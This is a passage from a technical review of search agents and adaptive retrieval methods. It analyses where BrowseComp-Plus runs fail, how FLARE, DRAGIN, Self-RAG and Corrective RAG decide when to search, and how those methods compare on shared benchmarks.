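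Memory therefore affects what the agents find. An agent that suspects the right answer can search for it by name and will probably retrieve a gold document, while one with no idea has to work from the clues. In the same tests, more than half of the agents' queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. Agents that retrieve gold documents have a large advantage partly because some of them already knew what to look for.

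The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, to reduce this advantage. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on them. With tools, GLM 5.1 scored 34%, compared with 68% on BrowseComp, although human searchers solved about 30% of both sets. Searches on the new questions also took more turns. Some of the short, successful runs on BrowseComp only confirmed a guess, so a stopping rule tuned on BrowseComp may end searches for recent or obscure facts too early.

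### Evidence never found, and evidence not used

Between 48% and 64% of the incorrect runs in the six-agent comparison never retrieved a gold document, meaning one that contains the answer. Most of these runs, 55% to 67% depending on the agent, did not retrieve any evidence document either, so the agent was probably searching in the wrong area and needed to return to the clues and try another hypothesis. The remaining runs found some of the evidence but no gold document. In those runs, the agent was in the right area and needed a more precise final query.

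The team blamed the agents' queries for these failures, since all six used the same search tool but their average share of gold documents ranged from 52% to 79%. The queries explain the differences between agents but not the failures they share. A better search tool can help all of them. When Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced a keyword search with the tool used in the six-agent comparison, GPT-5 made slightly fewer searches and its accuracy rose from 56% to 70%.

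In the other incorrect runs, the agent had retrieved at least one gold document. Kimi K2.6 had retrieved all the gold documents in 71% of these runs. More searching is unlikely to help in such cases. The agent needs to read the documents it has and check its answer against every clue.

Agents can retrieve a document without opening it. On BrowseComp-Plus, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that runs were correct 62% of the time if a gold document appeared in the search results and 87% of the time if the agent opened one. Part of this difference may come from easier questions, because agents open documents that look promising. *LiveBrowseComp* measured how often agents used supporting evidence, in their reasoning or answer, within three rounds of retrieving it. Each of the four agents tested did so less than a third of the time.

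Reading the right documents isn't always enough either. In the six-agent comparison, GPT-4o answered 87.5% of questions correctly when given all the evidence for each one and no search tool. GPT-4.1 had scored 93.5% in a similar test by Chen, Ma and colleagues. Some errors are only in the formatting. About 20% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers closely resembled the reference answer, and the paper suggests that cleaning up the formatting would recover roughly that many. This is probably optimistic, because an answer with one wrong digit also resembles the reference.

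A stopping rule would mainly help the runs that have found the evidence. After the first gold document, 58% to 74% of episodes added nothing new, and a rule that stopped the agent once it had all the evidence could avoid many of them. Stopping also saves searches when an agent has found nothing, but only a different query can lead it to the answer. The agent can't see the gold labels, so it has to judge which situation it is in.

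### Drifting, and holding on to a wrong idea

Two questions show different ways agents can fail. The first required identifying the author of a 2020 article. The co-creator of an audio work chosen for the Tribeca festival had interviewed this author. GLM 5.1 worked on one clue at a time. It identified the interviewer, used that to find the author, and answered correctly after 37 searches in 19 turns. Kimi K2.6 skipped the author and guessed at later parts of the puzzle, with queries about the video game Animal Crossing and patience as a life skill. It tried a new angle 54 times and ran out of budget after 90 searches without finding the author. A check for repeated queries would have caught little of this drift.

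The second question asked for a state bird, with clues about the state's population growth, the year its governor married and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states against the clues and reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 interpreted the border clue as allowing a state outside the United States. It chose Uttarakhand in India, found ways to make the other clues fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. The two agents made 37 and 38 searches, so a limit on searches would have affected them alike.

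Each search style succeeded on some questions where the other failed. GLM 5.1 was right and Kimi K2.6 wrong on 109 of the 830 questions, and the reverse was true on 68. An agent can change direction often and still do well, since 70% of Kimi K2.6's queries took a new angle and it was the second most accurate agent.

Stronger models also persist with wrong guesses. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) compares GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 on a question about an artist's interview. The artist's home town had about 114,000 people in 2019, and its current spelling dated from around 1316. GPT-5.5 first guessed Warrington, found nothing, and went back to the clues about population and spelling, which led it to Crawley and then to the right artist. Claude Opus 4.7 saw the name of a musician, Renato Paris, in an early result and kept searching for him. It added unverified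 details, including a connection with the Italian city of Forlì, and then looked up that city's history.

GPT-5.5's first guess was no better, but it dropped that guess when the search found no support. Over all 830 questions, GPT-5.5 averaged 13.5 searches and was right 83% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 6.8 searches and was right 70% of the time.

These cases can't show how much the starting hypothesis matters in general, but *DeepRewind* (2026) varied it experimentally. GPT-4o ranked five competing hypotheses by plausibility, and a research agent then started from either the most or the least plausible one. When an existing agent, Open Deep Research, started from the least plausible, later evidence overturned 46% of the conclusions it had accepted along the way. Adding a control layer that blocks risky conclusions and reverses those that new evidence contradicts reduced this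 by 26 percentage points.

### How many failures begin in exploration

In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find where failed runs go wrong. They took 300 problems from each of several benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 and human experts assigned each failed run to one of four stages: exploration, tool use, synthesis of the answer, or reaching the length limit. About 78% of the failures on BrowseComp began in exploration, before the agent had a reliable direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, which has more general assistant tasks.

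The labelling rule favours early stages because it assigns each run to the first stage at which the error became unrecoverable. An agent that starts badly and later misreads a document therefore counts only as an exploration failure. Labellers also have to guess whether the agent could still have recovered, and the GPT-5.5 run shows that recovery from a wrong start is possible. The 78% is compatible with the lower share of incorrect runs (48% to 64%) that never retrieved a gold document, because an agent can retrieve the right document and ignore it in favour of its own theory.

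Zhou and colleagues then measured how often agents in the BrowseComp runs used a query to investigate a specific candidate, and how often they changed direction. Runs with a lot of both succeeded most often. The success rate was 25% when agents pursued specific candidates but seldom changed direction, and 26% when they changed direction often without pursuing specific candidates. Kimi K2.6 made many specific guesses and changed direction many times in its search for the author, but still failed.

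Their remedy is to explore several hypotheses before choosing one. When the next step is unclear, the system proposes up to five directions, searches each with a limited budget, and compares the evidence. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 58.3% to 66.7%, but tool calls rose from 42 to 139 per question. A vote over five independent runs reached 65.0%. The scores differ by multiples of about 1.7 points, which suggests a test of 60 questions, so the lead over voting is probably a single question. Branching has a clearer advantage in the number of calls, averaging about 133 per question across the benchmarks, compared with about 205 for voting.

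### What a limit of 20 searches would lose

If useful evidence usually arrives early, a low search limit should eliminate few correct answers. The six-agent comparison estimates that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of correct answers. An agent with 70% accuracy would lose between 6 and 10 percentage points.

This estimate comes from runs that were not cut short. If the harness stopped an agent at its twentieth search, the agent would have to answer with what it had. It might have retrieved the right document without opening it, or found the correct answer without checking it. Stopping when the evidence first appears would also prevent agents from going back to documents they had skipped, which helped Tongyi-DeepResearch.

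Li, Jiang and colleagues tested actual limits on BrowseComp-Plus, and both accuracy and the share of runs that found gold documents kept rising until about 100 turns. Their turns include opening pages and finding text in them, and in their larger set of runs, about 60% of tool calls were searches. At that rate, 100 turns would be roughly 60 searches, three times the proposed limit.

A stronger agent may lose less accuracy when given less time. Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 five minutes per question, with an instruction to answer after three and a half minutes and no more tool use after that. It got 82 of 100 questions right, with an average of 23 tool calls. With an hour per question, it got 83 right, with an average of 27.

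## FLARE and DRAGIN: searching when the next words are uncertain

The agents on BrowseComp-Plus decided for themselves when to search, and most of their searches found no new evidence. In an older approach, the software around the model makes that decision using a test called a retrieval trigger. The software checks how confident the model is in each word as it writes its answer, and searches when the model seems unsure.

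FLARE (2023) and DRAGIN (2024) are two search triggers that later papers often use for comparison. Both were tested on models far weaker than today's, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But what each does after a failed lookup depends on its rules, which a stronger model would not change.

### How FLARE works

FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), relies on large models being fairly well calibrated, so that a low probability often means the model lacks the knowledge it needs. It builds an answer one sentence at a time:

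1. The software searches with the user's question, and the model drafts the first sentence using the results.
2. For each later sentence, the model writes a draft without any documents.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the draft goes into the answer unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the software turns the draft into a query and searches, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

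Let x be the question, y the answer so far, ŝ the draft and D the documents from the new search. Then:

next sentence = ŝ, if every token in ŝ has probability ≥ θ

next sentence = LM(D, x, y), otherwise

LM(D, x, y) is the sentence the model writes given D, x and y. No draft triggers a search when θ = 0, but nearly every draft does when θ = 1, because the model is rarely certain of every token.

A single token with probability below θ triggers a search, so long sentences trigger searches more often than short ones. If each token independently had a 2% chance of falling below θ, a 20-token sentence would trigger a search 33% of the time and a 40-token sentence 55% of the time.

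An error in the draft can make it a bad query. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when the right answer is the University of Delaware. Searching with that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. FLARE can avoid this by masking (removing) every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β. It can also have another model write a question for each doubtful phrase, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods scored about the same.

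Jiang and colleagues also tried having the model request searches by writing commands in its answer. The model requested too few searches, but too many could disrupt the answer. They therefore raised the probability of the bracket that opens a command, and blocked that bracket for a few tokens after each search. The block prevents immediate repeats, but it applies whether or not the search found anything. This version reached 42.4% exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0% for the version that checks probabilities.

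### How DRAGIN works

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argue that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to search, because the uncertain word may not matter. DRAGIN gives each token a score:

score = entropy × greatest later attention × stopword filter

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens at that position. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the model is certain and rises as more alternatives become plausible.

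Attention is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a new one. DRAGIN measures how much the following text depends on a token by the largest weight it receives from any later token. The stopword filter is 0 for common words such as "the" and "of", and 1 for all others.

DRAGIN has its own threshold, also written θ, and searches when any token's score exceeds it. This θ is not a probability, and Su and colleagues set it between 0.6 and 1.5, depending on the model and dataset. Attention is at most 1, so a score can never exceed the token's entropy.

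DRAGIN can score a token only after the model has written past it. If the score is too high, DRAGIN cuts the text off just before that token. It then builds a query from the 25 or 35 earlier tokens that the model attended to most when writing that token, kept in their original order. These tokens can come from the question as well as the answer. The model continues from the cut with the three best passages from the search in its prompt.

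### One sentence through both

Suppose a model is answering the question about the Colorado orogeny and drafts "The eastern sector extends into the High Plains." Its confidence in the region is high, but it could have phrased the sentence differently. After "into", it assigns a probability of 0.35 to "the", 0.25 to "what", and 0.20 each to "Colorado" and "a".

The probabilities and attention weights below are invented, but the thresholds, 0.8 for FLARE and 1.2 for DRAGIN, are ones used in the papers. Each word counts as one token, the entropies use natural logarithms, and the words not shown have high probabilities and low scores. The last row shows a variant in which the model is unsure of the region and writes "Great Plains" instead.

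| Word | Probability | Entropy | Greatest later attention | Stopword filter | DRAGIN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.35 | 1.36 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Plains | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Great (variant) | 0.30 | 1.97 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.58 |

With "High Plains", FLARE searches because a token probability of 0.35 is below the threshold of 0.8. The search is unnecessary, since the model was uncertain only about the phrasing. DRAGIN does not search because its stopword filter sets the score of "the" to zero. Even without the filter, the score would be only 0.41, which is too low to trigger a search.

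For "Great Plains", both methods search, but with different queries. If β is 0.4, FLARE removes "the" and "Great" and searches for "The eastern sector extends into Plains". This query doesn't mention the Colorado orogeny, because the draft didn't. DRAGIN can take those words from the question if the model attended to them when it wrote "Great".

Su and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which the model was asked how many people the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, can seat. The model correctly named the Androscoggin Bank Colisée but guessed a capacity of 4,250. DRAGIN cut the text before that number, searched for "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity", and found the right figure, 3,677.

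FLARE searched one sentence earlier because the model had given the arena's unusual name a low probability. It then removed "Androscoggin" and "Bank" from the query, retrieved an irrelevant passage and got the answer wrong. Masking helps when the low-probability words are errors, as in the Biden example, but it also removes names that are correct but rare.

### FLARE's original results

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, with up to 500 questions per dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match was 28.2% without search, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. The best competing method, which used hand-written examples to teach the model to split a question into smaller ones, reached 47.8%.

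Most of FLARE's advantage over simpler repeated search came from its queries. Searching for every sentence with the previous sentence as the query gave an exact match score of 39.0%. Using the draft of the next sentence instead raised the score to 48.8%, and masking doubtful words accounts for roughly the remaining two points of FLARE's advantage. The trigger mainly avoided unnecessary searches.

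The threshold study supports this. As Jiang and colleagues raised θ from 0 to 1, accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA stopped improving once FLARE was searching for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common sense, accuracy fell once FLARE was searching for more than 50%. Unneeded documents can therefore make answers worse as well as waste searches. Even a single search at the start lowered accuracy on StrategyQA to 68.6%, from 72.9% without search, while FLARE reached 77.3%. The test had only 229 questions, so FLARE answered just ten more correctly than the model did without search.

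FLARE usually worked well when it searched for 40% to 80% of sentences, but the threshold θ that produced this rate varied by dataset. Jiang and colleagues used separate development questions to choose θ = 0.4 for StrategyQA and 0.8 for the other datasets. Choosing θ this way for a new task would require questions with known answers.

The gains were smaller on tasks with longer answers. On ASQA, whose ambiguous questions each need several answers, FLARE scored 41.3%, compared with 40.0% for a single search. On two other datasets, one of conversations and one of open-ended explanations, FLARE gave no significant gain. FLARE also needs several model calls per question, and Jiang and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that experiments are relatively expensive.

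### DRAGIN's comparison

Su and colleagues compared the two triggers on three small open models: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on Llama. They reimplemented FLARE so that every method ran in the same setup. The table gives exact match and the average number of searches per question on 1,000 HotpotQA questions.

| Model | No search | One search at the start | FLARE | FLARE searches | DRAGIN | DRAGIN searches |
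|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 22.3% | 26.3% | 18.0% | 3.4 | 31.4% | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.4% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 1.1 | 23.2% | 3.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% | 1.1 | 28.8% | 3.2 |

On Llama-2-13B, the two methods searched about equally often, but FLARE did worse than no search and DRAGIN did much better. On Vicuna-13B, FLARE searched about once per question and lost more than half of the answers that the model got right without searching. A single search at the start improved that model's score, so FLARE's problem was its timing or its queries.

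Another test suggests that the timing of searches and the wording of queries both mattered. On Llama-2-13B, DRAGIN's trigger combined with FLARE's way of writing queries scored 26.2%, 8 points above FLARE and 5 points below DRAGIN. Better timing therefore explains somewhat more of the difference than better queries. But a single search at the start does at least as well as this combination and takes less computation.

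FLARE's low scores may be partly due to the reimplementation. The original FLARE always starts by searching with the question, but in Su and colleagues' counts, FLARE averaged only 0.3 searches per question for Vicuna-13B on IIRC, a reading comprehension dataset. Their version must therefore have skipped the opening search on at least some questions, or left it out of the count. In the hockey example, the model wrote its first sentence from memory, which suggests that the search was skipped. On Llama-2-13B, the opening search alone added 4 points. The small models may also have been less well calibrated than text-davinci-003, which would hurt a method that relies on raw probabilities.

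The paper's text overstates how well both methods did in places. It describes FLARE as needing the fewest searches on every dataset, but by its own counts FLARE made 5.5 searches per question with Llama-2-13B on IIRC, more than any other method and almost twice DRAGIN's 2.8. DRAGIN had the highest exact match or accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were Llama-2-13B on IIRC, where searching once scored higher, and Llama-2-7B on StrategyQA, where not searching did.

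DRAGIN can also search almost constantly. On StrategyQA with Llama-2-13B, it averaged 4.8 searches per question, while a method that searched for every sentence averaged 4.9. Accuracy rose only from 65.0% without search to 68.9% with DRAGIN. A higher threshold would reduce the number of searches, possibly with little loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, exact match stayed between 29.3% and 30.4% as Su and colleagues raised the threshold θ from 0.3 to 1.0.

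### When the lookup finds nothing

Suppose the model writes "Great Plains" and the search returns documents that don't mention the Colorado orogeny. FLARE has the model rewrite the sentence with these documents in its prompt, then adds the new sentence to the answer without checking its probabilities, since the second line of the formula puts no condition on the result. FLARE would accept the new sentence even if the model wrote "Great Plains" again with equally low probabilities, or copied a different region from an irrelevant page.

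The next draft builds on that sentence. After writing that the sector extends into the Great Plains, the model may assign high probability to the elevation it gives for the Great Plains, so FLARE does not search again. The model treats its guess about the sector as given, and FLARE never goes back to revise it.

FLARE also discards the documents from earlier searches to keep the prompt within the model's input limit. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the prompt had room for only two documents. Later drafts use no documents, so finding a useful page doesn't make the model more confident about the next sentence. If two sentences need the same page, FLARE may have to find it twice.

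These rules prevent a loop on any one sentence. A five-sentence answer can trigger at most five rounds of searching after the opening search, although a round may contain several queries if FLARE writes its queries as questions. FLARE therefore wastes at most one round per sentence when the source lacks the answer. But it also can't retry when its first query misses an answer that is in the source, even if one rewording might have found it.

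Two programming libraries add a limit on the total number of rounds, regardless of what the searches return. LangChain's *FlareChain* has a setting for the maximum number of iterations, and an example in LlamaIndex's *FLARE Query Engine* sets the limit to seven.

DRAGIN resumes at the word where it stopped. If the retrieved documents are useless, the model may be just as uncertain about "Great" as before, so the new word could again score above θ. If DRAGIN tested that word, it would probably repeat almost the same query and enter a loop, because the text before the cut has not changed.

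Su and colleagues describe a new search only at a later position in the text. They do not say whether DRAGIN tests the replacement word at the original position, and the scoring formula does not exempt it. Neither the paper nor the documentation for the *DRAGIN* code mentions a maximum number of searches. The only limit they give is on the length of the generated text, set at 64 to 128 tokens in the experiments.

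A limit of 64 tokens allows at most 64 searches if each new search must come at least one token after the last. But if DRAGIN can search repeatedly at the same token, the answer doesn't get longer, so the length limit can't stop the loop. The averages never exceeded five searches per question, so long loops were probably rare or absent in these tests.

DRAGIN has an advantage over FLARE here because it keeps the latest documents in the prompt while it tests the next words, so a useful passage can make the model more certain and prevent further searches. A useless passage doesn't do this unless it makes the model confident in a wrong answer, which also ends the searching.

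### Why neither method can give up

FLARE and DRAGIN have rules for starting a search but none for abandoning one. A low token probability is a sign that the model may be wrong if it relies on memory, which makes a search more worthwhile. But a search's value also depends on whether the source contains the answer and how likely a query is to find it, and neither method estimates these factors.

FLARE and DRAGIN also keep no record of failed searches, so repeated failures don't make them less likely to search the same source again. A doubtful word in the sixth sentence triggers a search as readily as one in the first. They stop searching when the model becomes confident or the answer is finished, neither of which means that the search succeeded. They can't abstain unless the model happens to write that it doesn't know.

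The same signal also leads to the opposite error, not searching when the model is wrong. If a model confidently writes a false date, no token falls below the threshold and the system does not search. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) objects to the whole family of methods on these grounds, because a model's internal signals may not reliably indicate whether it is correct. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) gives examples for DRAGIN from 2WikiMultihopQA. In two of them, DRAGIN searched only after the model had written several wrong tokens, and in two others it never searched. These are selected cases, so they show that the errors occur but not how often.

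Training a model to express its uncertainty may give a better signal of when to search. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), FLARE and DRAGIN searched far more often than two methods that use such training and scored lower.

### Access to probabilities and attention

FLARE needs the probability of every token in the draft. OpenAI's interface for text-davinci-003 returned these, but many commercial interfaces now don't, or do so only for some models. DRAGIN also uses entropy, which can be computed exactly only from the probabilities of all possible tokens. A short list of the most likely ones gives an approximation. Su and colleagues acknowledge that DRAGIN also can't run through an interface that doesn't return attention weights. In practice, it needs a model that the user can download.

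The version of FLARE in which the model writes its own search commands avoids most of this problem because the software only has to read the text. LlamaIndex's example uses this version with GPT-4. But this version gives the decision to search back to the model, and it was less accurate in Jiang and colleagues' tests than the version that checked the probabilities.

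## Self-RAG, and the three triggers compared on the same questions

FLARE and DRAGIN use the model's uncertainty about its own words to decide when to search, but neither checks whether the retrieved documents are useful. Self-RAG trains the model to judge both when to search and whether the results are useful. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and trained the model to write them alongside its sentences. The software around the model reads these tokens and acts on them.

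| Token | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether the next sentence needs a search | Yes, no, or keep using the last passage |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the question | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up the sentence written from it | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the answer is a helpful response, true or not | 1 to 5 |

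### How the model learns the tokens

Ordinary text contains no such tokens, so Asai and colleagues first needed labelled examples. They collected between about 4,000 and 19,000 labels of each kind from GPT-4, then trained a copy of Llama 2, called the critic, to imitate GPT-4's labelling. They also checked 20 of GPT-4's labels of each kind by hand and agreed with 95% of those on retrieval and relevance, 90% on support and 80% on usefulness.

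The critic matched GPT-4, its teacher, on about 94% of retrieval and support labels, but on only 80% of relevance labels and 74% of usefulness labels. Relevance is the judgement that matters most after a failed search.

The critic then annotated about 150,000 existing pairs of instructions and answers. Wherever the critic marked a sentence as needing evidence, the software ran a search, inserted a passage and added the critic's verdicts. The final model, the generator, was trained to predict this annotated text. The training loss excluded the retrieved passages, so the generator learned to write the answers and verdicts but not the passages. After training, the generator works without the critic.

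### From tokens to an answer

Before each new sentence, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" for the retrieve token. It searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks, so the system searches unless the model assigns "no" at least four times the probability of "yes".

A search returns several passages, usually five or ten. The model writes a separate candidate sentence from each one, and the software scores the candidates:

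score = probability of the sentence + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

The relevance score is the probability of "relevant" divided by the combined probability of "relevant" and "irrelevant". The support score gives full credit for the probability of "fully" and half credit for "partially". The usefulness score ranges from −1 to 1. The software keeps the two best candidates at each step and returns the best complete answer. Users can change the weights on these scores without retraining the model. A higher weight on support made citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

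They can also change δ. Asai and colleagues varied it on PopQA, using questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages draw fewer than 100 views a month, and on PubHealth, which consists of health claims to label true or false. Raising δ sharply cut the number of searches on both. Accuracy fell much more on PopQA than on PubHealth, probably because a model can often judge a health claim from general knowledge but has rarely memorized facts about an obscure person. As with FLARE's threshold, a setting that saves searches with little loss of accuracy on one kind of question can lose many correct answers on another.

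### When every passage is irrelevant

Suppose a search about the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny returns one page about Colorado's mountains and one about the Great Plains, and the model rates both as irrelevant. It still writes a candidate sentence from each. Say the first scores 0.2 for relevance and 0.1 for support, and the second scores 0.1 for relevance and 0.9 for support, with everything else equal. The second wins, with a total of 1.0 against 0.3, because it accurately repeats an irrelevant page. The scores only rank the candidates, so the model picks one even when all of them score low.

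The answer carries the "irrelevant" mark, which could warn a user or another program. But the published algorithm has no step that rewords the query, searches again for the same sentence or abstains. Self-RAG, like FLARE, therefore wastes at most one round of searching per sentence when the source lacks the answer, though the next sentence can trigger a new search.

The training data may train the model to keep answering normally after a useless passage. If the critic found no passage that was relevant to a sentence and supported it, the software inserted one of the passages at random and kept the original sentence after it.

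Self-RAG seldom makes up for a failed search by answering from memory, though. On PopQA and TriviaQA, only 2% of its correct answers did not appear in the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for the models that Asai and colleagues compared it with. Relying on the passages ties answers to evidence, but the model may miss answers that it could have remembered.

The relevance judgement can also be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a page about *Lying*, a book by Sam Harris. It marked the page as relevant, named Harris as the author and marked the answer as fully supported. A rule that searched again whenever a page was marked irrelevant would not have caught this error.

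### Corrective RAG adds one more search

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave the system a second source to try. They trained a small separate model, the evaluator, to score how relevant each retrieved document is to the question, on a scale from −1 to 1. What happens next depends on two thresholds, which for PopQA were 0.59 and −0.99:

- If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the software filters out irrelevant parts of the documents and the model answers from the rest.
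- If every document scores below the lower threshold, the software discards them all. ChatGPT rewrites the question as keywords, and the software searches the web.
- In all other cases, the model gets both the filtered documents and the web results.

The fallback runs only once. The software filters the web pages with the same evaluator, and the model answers from whatever remains. If the web has nothing useful either, the system still gives an answer after one extra search.

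Corrective RAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 52.8% to 59.8% with Self-RAG's trained model, and from 54.9% to 61.8% when Yan and colleagues combined it with the full Self-RAG method. The fallback search seems to explain only a small part of this gain. Adding web results to every question raised the plain retrieval system's accuracy by only one point, to 53.8%. Discarding the rejected documents mattered even less, since keeping them alongside the web results lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Without document filtering, Corrective RAG dropped to 54.2%, so most of the gain came from removing irrelevant text.

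*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026), a later reproduction, used the same evaluator with a different small model but had no fallback for rejected documents. When the evaluator rejected every document, the model answered from memory. This happened on 18% of PopQA questions, and the model got 36% of them right, compared with 78% when the evaluator accepted a document. Its accuracy from memory was 73% on questions about countries but zero on questions about authors, composers or directors.

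Yalavarthi also examined nine of the evaluator's decisions in detail and found that it mostly checked whether names matched. It gave a low score to a correct document about who directed *Titanic*, which in a real run could have triggered an unnecessary web search. On questions about people's religion, it usually accepted the documents, but only 5% of the answers were right. A page about the right person may not mention their religion, and so may not answer the question.

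### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

FLARE, DRAGIN and Self-RAG each did well in their own papers, but those papers used different models and questions. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods on the same test. Eight were published pipelines, including FLARE and DRAGIN. The other 27 were simpler measures of uncertainty. With these, the model first answers without searching. A small classifier then uses a score, such as the average entropy of the answer's tokens, to decide whether to search once and answer again.

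Every method used Llama 3.1 8B, a keyword search of Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six datasets. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives some of the results on HotpotQA, with averages per question.

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 28.6% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 41.0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| IRCoT | 43.8% | 3.5 | 3.45 |
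| DRAGIN | 43.0% | 5.1 | 2.56 |
| SeaKR | 42.4% | 9.9 | 1.76 |
| Highest token entropy | 41.4% | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| FLARE | 37.2% | 5.1 | 4.07 |
| Rowen (hybrid version) | 35.4% | 59.8 | 7.63 |

IRCoT uses each new sentence of reasoning as a query until it reaches an answer, with no uncertainty trigger. SeaKR measures uncertainty from the model's internal states, and Rowen checks whether answers agree across languages and models.

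DRAGIN's lead over a single search is ten questions out of 500, or two percentage points. The standard deviation of these scores is also about two points, so the lead could easily be chance. FLARE searched four times per question and still did worse than one search at the start.

Repeated searching had a clearer benefit on 2WikiMultihopQA, where a single search scored 37.4%, FLARE 42.4%, IRCoT 45.4% and DRAGIN 45.6%. Because IRCoT nearly matched DRAGIN, DRAGIN's gain seems to come from searching more than once rather than from the timing of its searches. The trigger did reduce the number of searches, from 4.4 per question with IRCoT to 2.9 with DRAGIN.

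Those savings look smaller if we also count model calls. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN made 5.8 calls per question and IRCoT made 4.4. On HotpotQA, SeaKR made about half as many searches as IRCoT but almost three times as many model calls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that a call to a commercial model can cost more than a search. The entropy method avoided only one search in a hundred. It also doubled the number of model calls, because the model had to write an answer before the software could measure its uncertainty.

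A trigger helps more when the model can answer many of the questions without searching. On TriviaQA, the entropy method searched on 22% of questions and used only 1.2 model calls per question. It scored 65.0%, compared with 61.0% for always searching.

Even the number of model calls is a rough measure of compute. Some of the simpler methods compare several sampled answers, yet the study lists them at two calls or fewer, so its count appears to leave out the extra samples. Yan and colleagues' running times for Corrective RAG also exclude retrieval, where the fallback adds most of its delay.

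### What near-random self-knowledge means

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested whether each method could identify the questions the model would answer correctly without searching, an ability they call self-knowledge. One of their measures is the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the method assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen question the model can answer from memory than to a randomly chosen one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

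On HotpotQA, DRAGIN scored 0.51 and FLARE 0.54, compared with 0.70 for average token entropy. Across the six datasets, DRAGIN ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. It marked every HotpotQA question as needing a search, and was right on 71% of them only because the model got that share wrong from memory.

DRAGIN can answer well despite these scores because extra searches and better queries help whether or not the trigger detects what the model can already answer. The test also judges whole questions, whereas DRAGIN decides where in an answer to search, so its timing may still be useful. But the scores undermine the idea that DRAGIN saves searches by skipping questions the model can answer without them.

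Even perfect self-knowledge can't prevent wasted searches, because it doesn't reveal whether a search would find the answer. On MuSiQue, a single search lowered accuracy from 10.6% to 10.0%, yet the five simple measures that the study examines most closely triggered searches on at least 99% of the questions. The measures correctly indicated that the model couldn't answer the questions on its own, but almost all of the searches were wasted.

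### Self-RAG against trained confidence

The eight pipelines in that study do not include Self-RAG. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares all three triggers with a model trained to state its confidence. After its reasoning, the model gives a confidence s between 0 and 1. Training rewards it with 2s − s² if the answer is right and −s² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is π, the expected reward is

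π(2s − s²) − (1 − π)s² = 2πs − s²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence s equals π, the true chance of being right, so the model does best by stating that chance. If the chance is 30%, a stated confidence of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while 0.9 gives −0.27. On 2WikiMultihopQA, training cut the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 from 88.5% to 3.2%.

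In the retrieval test, each system first answered without searching. It could then search once, and if it did, it answered again. The table combines results on 500 questions from each of five datasets.

| Method | Questions searched | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Always search | 100% | 28.4% | 36.4% |
| Self-RAG 7B | 46.2% | 6.5% | 16.7% |
| Self-RAG 13B | 29.5% | 8.8% | 22.4% |
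| FLARE | 99.0% | 20.8% | 30.6% |
| DRAGIN | 76.8% | 32.7% | 43.2% |
| Stated confidence, untrained | 13.1% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| Stated confidence, trained | 48.1% | 41.6% | 50.5% |

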